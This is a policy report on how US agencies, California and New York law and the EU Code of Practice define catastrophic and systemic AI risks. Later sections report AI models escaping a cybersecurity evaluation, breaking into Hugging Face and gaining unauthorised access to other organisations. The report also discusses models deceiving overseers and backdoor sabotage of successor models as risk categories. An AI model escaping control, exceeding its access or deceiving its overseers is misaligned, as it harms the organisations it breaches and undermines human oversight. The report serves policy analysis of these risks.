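CBRN comes first only because the list is alphabetical. Most entries describe failures of products that people already use. The list has no entry for AI that speeds up its own development or escapes human control, although the companies had begun to include both risks in their frameworks.

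NIST said it considered only risks with an existing evidence base and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This rule doesn't fully account for its list. NIST included CBRN weapons even though it cited research in which language models gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offers, and it conceded that some of the abilities it described were beyond existing tools. Biden's order had named three dangerous abilities: helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The profile has headings for weapons and cyberattacks but none for evading human control.

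The misuse guidance has a similar gap. It repeats the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", including the part about evading control, but excludes accidental harm. A model could therefore fall within the guidance because it might deceive its overseers, even though the guidance deals only with misuse by people.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute also asked developers to count only marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do. It warned that a dangerous ability is only part of that risk, because an attacker usually has to complete a chain of tasks and a model may help with only some of them. Controls on laboratory materials may matter more than what a chatbot writes. The guidance has detailed appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on abusive imagery, which the institute described as a harm already happening.

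### An instruction to remove three subjects

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its general risk framework, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). A notice above the framework's online text acknowledges the instruction and says a revision is in progress.

More than a year after the White House asked for changes, version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is still the official text. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March briefing for an advisory committee, quoted the instruction and listed the revised framework among work still to come. The framework's overview page announces a new project from April 2026, on AI in critical infrastructure, but still offers version 1.0 for download with a note that NIST is revising it.

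The instruction names the framework, not the 2024 profile, but three of the profile's twelve entries cover the same subjects: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. It is unclear how much NIST would have to change. It could delete the phrase "climate change" and still ask developers to measure how much electricity they use. Bias is harder to separate from the politics. A lending system that rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group is making errors, whatever one thinks of diversity programmes, and the framework lists fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

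The administration is still interested in what models tell people. In the same Action Plan, it asks for research into whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points and censorship. The framework would no longer cover political falsehoods from American models, but the government would evaluate Chinese models for propaganda, so a model's origin now matters more than the kind of harm.

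### From "Safety" to "Super Intelligence"

The AI Safety Institute began in 2023 with a mission to lead American work on AI safety and trust. In late May 2025, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* that the planned new name would keep the word "Safety". Within days, the Commerce Department had instead chosen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, but promised that AI systems would still have to meet national security standards.

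Under its mission statement, CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors, other covert behaviour and malign foreign influence in the systems of America's adversaries. The statement doesn't mention discrimination, privacy, radiological or nuclear weapons, or loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but the March 2026 briefing shows that CAISI's national security tests matched the named ones, covering cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

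In September 2026 the White House began a campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". The centre changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, recounts how the Homeland Security secretary corrected a reporter's use of "AI" during a nationwide halt to air traffic.

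The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page hardly differs from the 2025 version. The new text replaces "AI" with "SI" and the name of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff", but keeps the same three example risks, word for word. The larger change came in 2025, when the government replaced "safety and trust" with a short list of security threats.

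Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at almost everything, and many regard such a system as a distinct danger. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) page, retitled by the end of September 2026, uses the term for the whole field of AI, though it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". An official who wants to write guidance about superintelligence in the older sense now needs another word.

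NIST's work in November 2026 went beyond the three named threats. On 2 November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The January 2025 guidance had left out accidents. A week later NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) invited comments on a draft taxonomy that sorts attacks on AI agents by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. The taxonomy covers attacks on AI systems, so it can't replace a list of the harms those systems could cause people.

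CAISSI followed on 24 November with a draft on "uplift", the term Google DeepMind and others use for the extra help a model gives a would-be attacker. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments. A shared way of measuring uplift would help officials compare companies' results, even if each company kept its own threshold.

Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It had founded the institute in 2023 to examine dual-use capabilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. With the new name, it emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the research agenda the institute published that spring still included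 autonomous systems and the ways AI influences people, so it covered a wider range of subjects than the mission statement of its American counterpart.

### A secret threshold for cyber capability

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a federal category of "covered frontier model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

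A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence.

The period requested in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines, but both the May draft and the final order forbade an FDA-style system, according to Tech Policy Press.

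The definition depends entirely on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws. This narrow scope fits the order's purpose, since much of the text is about defending government networks. The order also treats covered models as useful for defence, and asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate.

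This is a rare case in which a government agency sets a capability threshold itself. Outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA's threshold is a good one, or whether it is above or below OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability, because the tests are classified. There are sensible reasons for secrecy, since a published test could show attackers which techniques the government worries about and let developers train their models to pass. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finished the voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it.

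### Deaths, dollars and conduct

State legislators instead defined the harm by its size and by how the AI system contributed to it. California's legislature passed the first such definition in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against "critical harms". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it selected models by their cost and computing power when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

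Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) | RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 100 or more dead or seriously injured |
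| Financial loss | At least $500 million in damage, except for CBRN weapons | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon |
| Cyberattacks | A model attacks critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for doing so | A model carries out an attack without meaningful human oversight | No separate entry |
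| Other conduct by the model | Acts with limited oversight that would be serious crimes if a person committed them | Acts without meaningful oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | Acts without meaningful human intervention that would be serious crimes |
| Loss of control | No separate entry | A model evades the control of its developer or user | No separate entry |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing | Nothing |

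For SB 1047 and RAISE, "serious crimes" is shorthand for offences that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. All three texts require a harm to meet tests of both scale and conduct, except in SB 1047's final category. Under SB 53, for example, a disaster of any size does not count unless it involves one of the listed kinds of conduct.

SB 53 sets a threshold of 50 casualties, which is more precise than the vetoed bill's "mass casualties", a term courts would have had to interpret. The drawback of this precision is that the law covers a closed list of risks, which excludes any danger legislators failed to foresee. The exact numbers also look negotiated, since New York's legislature required about twice as many casualties as California's in a similar law.

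That difference did not last, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it on California's model. SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. The definition is spreading by imitation, and companies that operate nationally have a reason to prefer one definition to several.

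SB 53 also sets a single baseline, while the companies use different ones. It excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer because a competitor's chatbot gives the same one.

### A hospital attack under SB 53

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to break into a regional hospital network. The model chooses the targets and writes the malicious code, and a gang member approves each step. Ambulances have to turn back, surgeons cancel operations and 70 patients die. The hospitals lose $1.4 billion, $200 million in ruined equipment and the rest in lost income and overtime.

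The deaths alone meet SB 53's threshold for scale. The financial losses might not have, because the law counts "damage to, or loss of, property", and a court could decide that only the equipment qualifies. New York's original wording, which included "rights in money", would have covered more of the losses.

The attack does not meet the test of conduct. The gang made no CBRN weapon, and the model did not evade control, since it did what its user wanted. The model took part in a cyberattack, but a person supervised it throughout, and the law doesn't require the supervisor to have good intentions. The incident probably falls outside the definition, and would even if 7,000 people had died. The result might have been different under SB 1047, because that bill covered precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

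SB 53 covers the same attack if the gang gives the model a single order and leaves it to work alone for a week, unless only 40 people die or suffer serious injury and the property loss stays under $1 billion.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for dealing with the catastrophic risks the law defines. A company could leave human-directed hacking out of its framework and still comply, although OpenAI's own cyber thresholds go further. This limit on the law's scope is odd, because a model that makes a skilled criminal ten times more productive may be dangerous long before any model can run an attack alone.

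The law's duty to report incidents is somewhat broader. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and a single death or injury is enough if the developer lost control of the model or someone stole or tampered with its weights. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls may count even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a break-in like the one by OpenAI's unreleased model at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost well under a billion dollars, it would be reportable under these rules only if it involved this kind of deception and added risk.

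Many harms on NIST's list fall outside this definition. If a chatbot encouraged 60 users to kill themselves over two years, it would be hard to argue that the deaths were a single incident. Biased hiring and mass disinformation involve none of the listed conduct. Other California laws may apply to these harms, but SB 53 does not require a developer to consider them in its framework.

### Who decides how much risk is too much

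SB 53 defines which outcomes are catastrophic, but it lets each large developer describe in its own framework the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause them. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore keep the different thresholds for biological risk they already had. The law gives these thresholds a legal function, because it provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework.

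Ziosi and colleagues defend this division of labour. They argue that companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state should trust them to design their own practices, but make them disclose the evidence and give public bodies the power to check it. Rules written too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed, so they want the law to produce the evidence for better rules later.

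The approach depends on the state being able to check what companies tell it. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials must also decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, and the report states that these early choices "will ground how California manages risks for years to come". If the first frameworks that regulators accept are vague, later developers will have little reason to write better ones.

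The report also identifies AI that fully automates AI research as a challenge for the law. SB 53's definition does not list it. A company whose models began improving their successors without human help would have to classify the danger under another heading, such as evading control, even though the company might have approved every step.

The people who write about these rules also move between the institutions involved. By the time the report appeared, one contributor worked at the Californian office that receives incident reports and another at Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. These moves help to explain how ideas and vocabulary spread between companies and governments without a formal process, though they are not evidence of improper influence.

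Federal legislators have proposed a much broader definition. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, covers loss of control, scheming by AI systems, foreign adversaries' use of AI as a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage, so it could cover gradual harms that SB 53 cannot. But "significant erosion" is much harder to test for than help with a pathogen, and developers could reasonably ask how they would show that a model was safe by that standard.

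Two proposals from November 2026 would give public authorities more control over the scale. The American paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that government agencies set the hazard levels. In its report *Guardrails for growth*, a British House of Commons committee called for a definition of which harms matter and which risks are acceptable.

Public levels would prevent a developer from relaxing a threshold just as its own model approached it. The committee's request is politically difficult, because a government that defines acceptable risk has to say openly how much danger it will tolerate in return for the benefits of AI. Companies now make that choice whenever they set a threshold, but they do not answer to voters.

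Agencies would still depend on developers for access and often for expertise, but the NSA's threshold shows that an agency can set one itself rather than leave the decision to the industry. Other regulators cannot use that threshold as a common scale because it is secret and covers only cyber capability.

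## How did the EU Code of Practice arrive at four systemic risks?

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk by its source, its impact and how far it can spread. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model. Unlike California's SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or size of loss.

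Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, problems of human control, disinformation, loss of privacy, and harmful bias and discrimination. The recital attributes several of these to "international approaches", so legislators had borrowed from existing lists before drafting of the Code began. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

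The Act left the list of systemic risks to the Code. Article 56 calls for their type and nature, and Recital 116 calls for a "risk taxonomy", but neither specifies how many risks there should be or which matter most. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, raised doubts about this arrangement in a note printed in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). It pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign a voluntary code. It suggested that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines, but the list stayed in the Code.

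Much of the later argument was about the word "specific". On a strict reading, a risk is systemic only if it would largely disappear if people went back to models more than a year old. Help with engineering a pathogen might pass this test, but biased screening of job applicants would not, because older and cheaper models are biased too. On a looser reading, a risk also qualifies if the most advanced models expose a very large number of people to it. The definition's mention of "reach" gives the looser reading some support, but reach is only one way for a risk to affect the market, and specificity is a separate condition.

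### Six risks, then five, then four

Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote three drafts. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, then set the final list in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline. In the table, "main list" means that every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
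|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Main list | Main list | Main list, now with accidents as well as attacks | Main list |
| Cyber offence | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list, under its old name | Main list |
| Manipulation | Main list, as "persuasion and manipulation" | Main list, as "large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Main list, as "harmful manipulation" | Main list |
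| Automated AI research | Main list, with its own entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Possible source of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Main list | Main list, if large-scale and illegal | Optional list | Example to draw on when looking for further risks |
| Privacy | Example of a further risk | Additional risk to consider | Optional list | Example to draw on when looking for further risks |
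| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Additional risk to consider | Optional list | Example to draw on when looking for further risks |
| Risks on the main list | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The first draft described each risk in a sentence or two and asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk was systemic. A month later the chairs published the criteria they had used. Some came from the Act, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how fast it arrives and whether it is reversible. The chairs also used practical criteria, including whether major international documents recognised the risk, whether a model's provider could assess it, and whether companies, scientists or others had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed.

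The last of these, "established practice", favoured risks that AI companies were already testing for. But it did not exclude discrimination, which was still on the main list in December. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the practical criteria because they might change over time and depend on a signatory's circumstances.

The chairs removed discrimination from the main list in the same draft. The December version had covered, for example, the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions and the possibility that developers would pass its illegal patterns on to many products, but it excluded deliberate misuse. In March the chairs said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which is the strict reading of Article 3(65). They also considered some of the omitted risks serious but better addressed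 elsewhere, in the Act's rules for AI systems or in other EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

Automated AI research lost its own entry earlier, in December 2024. The chairs explained that a capability is not itself a risk but belongs in the analysis of risks. That classification is sensible, but the concern also changed. In the December draft, the concern was that models could "greatly accelerate" AI research and lead to unpredictable developments. The final text defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mentions models that create or improve other models only as one way this might happen. A company whose models doubled the pace of its research while remaining under its control could meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research without meeting this definition.

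The treatment of fundamental rights changed with each draft. The November 2024 draft listed harms to them among the further harms a signatory "may" consider. The December draft required signatories to consider them, and the March draft listed them under "other types of risks for potential consideration". The final text made risks to fundamental rights one of five broad types from which every signatory must start its search for risks. The chairs explained their changes in notes attached to the drafts, but the final chapter has no such note, so it is unclear whether they meant this last change as a concession to their critics.

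Manipulation stayed on the list throughout, but its definition changed more than any other. The first version included loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. The March version focused on people making decisions they would not otherwise have made, and also covered large-scale fraud. The final version again covered the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and again referred to large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. Manipulation's place on the list is questionable under the strict reading of "specific", because older models can also write persuasive messages.

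### What a signatory must assess

Appendix 1 of the final chapter combines a fixed list of risks with a search for others. The search starts from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories must draw on the appendix's examples of these types, which include major accidents, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. The final version added public mental health and the concentration of power.

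A signatory first lists the potentially systemic risks that its model might pose. It must consider research, incidents and near misses involving similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk. The appendix lists three essential features: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Other features, such as speed and irreversibility, make a risk more likely to count as systemic. Finally, the signatory decides which risks are systemic.

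Suppose a provider's staff find, shortly before releasing a new model, that it ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower. They also find that it can often identify the author of an anonymous post from a few paragraphs. Both problems go on the initial list, since non-discrimination and privacy are among the examples. The staff may then conclude that the bias is not systemic because older models have it too. They would find the threat to anonymity much harder to dismiss, because no earlier model could identify authors this way.

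The provider cannot set aside the four specified systemic risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) in this way. It must analyse each one, however unlikely its staff think it is. For each, it must write scenarios, run state-of-the-art evaluations, model how the harm could come about, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring the risk after release.

The same steps apply to any other risk that the provider has judged to be systemic, so most of its freedom lies in deciding which risks qualify. In the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, the provider must describe how it identified risks, so officials can question a decision to leave one out. Officials may also be able to influence that process without rewriting the Code. If the AI Office published evidence that chatbots were worsening many users' mental health, for example, signatories would have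 to take it into account when compiling their lists of risks.

The four risks also carry a stricter duty to set risk tiers, the levels a company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For other systemic risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but Samwald and colleagues allow no such exception for the four. OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation is therefore difficult to reconcile with the Code, even if the company is right that the risk is hard to measure before release.

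### How the tiers borrow from company thresholds

The tiers have the same basic form as the companies' capability thresholds. The December draft described an "if-then" requirement, under which a developer puts certain protections in place if its model has a certain capability. The first policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also worked this way. In the final chapter, a signatory must define its tiers in terms of model capabilities, though it may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not reached. The signatory must also describe the protections it would need at each tier.

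The third draft included two partial examples of tiers that the chairs considered unacceptable. In the first, a model could completely automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. This is a capability threshold like those the companies use. The chairs also described the security a developer would need before its model reached this tier, and admitted that such security did not yet exist. In the second example, a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors. This tier depends on the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities.

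The drafters originally wanted more uniformity. In December 2024 they asked for an unacceptable tier for every risk a signatory identified and, where possible, a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The March draft removed the common scale because it contradicted signatories' freedom to define tiers differently. In response to feedback, it also made tiers optional for risks outside the main list. The final rule requires a tier that the model has not reached, but does not require a company to label any tier unacceptable.

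As a result, the Code standardizes the names of four risks but not their levels. A company can keep its existing threshold and present it as a tier, as OpenAI did with its High level for CBRN. METR (2025) could combine the Code with elements of company policies in its sample framework because they were structured so similarly.

Company practice also affects the Code's standards for good work. The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best at a given time. "State of the art" has to go beyond this, which should prevent companies from settling on a low common standard. But the AI Office needs its own expertise to show that a better method exists.

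Much of the Code's form came from the companies, but the Code adds duties that their original policies lacked, which make it harder to ignore an inconvenient result. Signatories must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must leave a safety margin that allows for weak testing and for safeguards that users get around. If a model's risk is not acceptable, they may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it is.

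### Objections to the list

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected to the treatment of fundamental rights in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT pointed out that Recital 110 mentions bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, yet the drafters had made all three optional. It blamed a narrow interpretation of the Act that required a causal link between high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act made a similar complaint to the Commission that month, arguing that a code of practice should not turn a legal requirement into a voluntary one.

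The chairs had the stronger argument about the wording of Article 3(65), since a recital cannot remove a condition that the article itself contains. But their reading gives the recital's examples little effect. If bias can almost never be specific to the most advanced models, it is odd that legislators chose it to illustrate a systemic risk. A more natural compromise would have kept discrimination on the main list for cases where a new capability leads people to trust a model with decisions they would not have given an older one.

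The chairs' second argument, that other laws handle discrimination better, has become weaker. It fits hiring software well, because the Act treats such software as a high-risk system and testing it in a real workplace is more informative than testing the underlying model. However, the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that they will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to systems inside regulated products from August 2028. Data protection law already applies, but one of the main alternatives the chairs relied on will arrive more than two years after the Code, which they could not have known in March 2025.

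The chairs also defended the optional list as a way to keep the Code from "locking in an inappropriately small set of systemic risks". A company could add a risk to its own assessment as evidence improved, but adding one to every company's assessment is harder. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes in its opening pages that signatories would need to sign any update, so a company could in principle stay with the old version.

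Hugging Face made the opposite objection. The company, which hosts models from many small developers, took part in the drafting. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the first draft paid too much attention to remote and speculative dangers. The company considered CBRN risk remote, persuasion too dependent on context to test in a model alone, and loss of control speculative and without a clear definition. It saw automated research as at most a factor in other risks. Only cyber offence and discrimination seemed to rest on specific models of harm, and even those raised questions about what a provider could measure.

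Its researchers thought careless deployment was the most likely source of large-scale harm, and that the drafters had missed it. They gave the example of AI-written code causing a worldwide outage like the one that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. A model might also wrongly assess many people's claims for unemployment benefit. Nobody in these cases intends harm, and the damage comes from many organisations relying on the same unreliable system.

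Hugging Face also attributed the draft's priorities to the chairs' need for a code that developers would sign. Several of the largest developers had already published frameworks on these subjects, so borrowing their categories made agreement easier. But this favoured companies that could afford specialised tests, while smaller developers depended on open research that did not yet exist for the more speculative risks. Hugging Face proposed grouping risks by how they arise instead: inappropriate use in critical settings, information security problems caused by scale, and the scaling up of abuse.

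The drafters accepted part of this criticism. In the second draft, which the European Commission published on 19 December, a week after Hugging Face's article, the chairs removed the separate entry for AI research. The final definition of loss of control is also clearer than the first. But all three categories that Hugging Face had called remote, speculative or unmeasurable stayed on the main list, while discrimination, one of the two it considered better grounded, was removed from it.

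Events have since weakened the claim that loss of control is speculative. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and then, in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw. The worry about ordinary deployment still stands, because outages and faulty benefit decisions fall under "critical sectors" or "society as a whole" in the appendix, where each company decides whether they are systemic.

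Some large companies considered the whole Code too broad. Meta said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The Act's text gives this complaint some support. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft and intrusion. It does not mention risk tiers, forecasts or independent outside evaluators, all of which appear in the Code. But the Code is only one way to comply, and a general duty to assess systemic risks gives providers little guidance until somebody explains what a good assessment contains.

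The chairs answered concerns about scope in their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed this threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, let providers contest it quickly, and make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. This response addressed smaller developers' concerns well but did little to address Meta's, because Meta was large enough to be among the intended providers.

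The drafts had also become less demanding in several places. The chairs dropped a fixed six-monthly re-evaluation and limited the duty to publish safety documents to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk. They attributed many of these changes to "stakeholders" without naming them, so it is hard to tell from the drafts alone which changes the companies had won.

### Who signed

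By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to sign, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the four systemic risks but has to show by other means that it follows the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

The list therefore applies to most of the best-known Western developers, but only because they agreed to it. Meta must still assess systemic risks under Article 55 if its models are advanced enough, but it may categorise them differently. It would probably have to explain leaving out any of the four, because the AI Office will be able to compare Meta's assessment with its competitors' reports.

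### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

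Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. A year earlier, the chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit and warned that the office lacked the staff to follow frontier developments. Staffing matters for the four risks because each company writes its own tiers, and someone has to judge whether those tiers are reasonable.

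On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers. Those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and, as the chairs had recommended, for whistleblowers.

The most serious inquiries concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports. In October the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*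 (2026), citing Euronews, links the requests to the Hugging Face incident and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the central doubt is whether the law covers a model that escapes from testing. Article 55 includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which favours the Commission. But a company might argue that the duty begins only when it places a model on the EU market. The drafters had noticed this problem. Their March text asked signatories only to "consider notifying" the AI Office about significant internal use of a model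 they did not plan to release in the EU, and left open whether such use counted as placing the model on the market.

If the Act does apply, the four risks fit the incidents reasonably well, so the AI Office would not need a new category to bring a case. A model that leaves its test environment may indicate a loss of control, and one that breaks into a company through an unknown flaw has shown an ability relevant to cyber offence. The final chapter also calls for developers to isolate models in ways that reduce the risk that they copy themselves out.

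It has announced no change to the list. The subjects Virkkunen described concern how companies test, protect and monitor their models, whichever risks they name. The Commission's published guidance has also dealt with other parts of the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), for example, offers a checklist for deciding who inside a company oversees, owns and checks each risk.

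The first formal cases may be close. According to Faisal, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip into January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies two days later.

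## What have the formal standards bodies done with these categories?

The formal standards bodies have written little about the risks that the companies' frameworks and the EU Code cover. Their main international texts on AI risk explain how an organisation should look for risks and let it decide which ones matter. The standards that the EU has requested are more specific about whom an AI system must not harm, but they concern high-risk uses such as education and hiring, not the Code's four risks.

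### From proposal to ballot

The international work happens in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC committee. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

Each project begins with a vote on whether to do the work. On 29 October 2024, SC 42 circulated the ISO/IEC proposal *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) and gave national bodies 12 weeks to vote. If they approve a project, a working group writes a working draft, and the subcommittee comments on a later version, the committee draft. For a full international standard, national bodies then vote on a draft international standard.

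The consultations are fairly short. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, listed a ten-week consultation on one committee draft and a twelve-week ballot on a draft international standard. But a whole project usually has an 18-, 24- or 36-month timetable. In July 2026, SC 42 was still working on the generative AI guidance, which was due in January 2027.

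In Europe, the European Commission requests standards to support a law from CEN and CENELEC, two standards bodies whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. A working group drafts the text and deals with objections. Since late 2025, the Commission has checked each draft against the law before the enquiry, the stage in which national bodies open the draft to public comment and vote on it. The working group then resolves the comments, and national bodies hold a final "formal vote". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the standard again after publication. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law only once the EU's Official Journal lists it.

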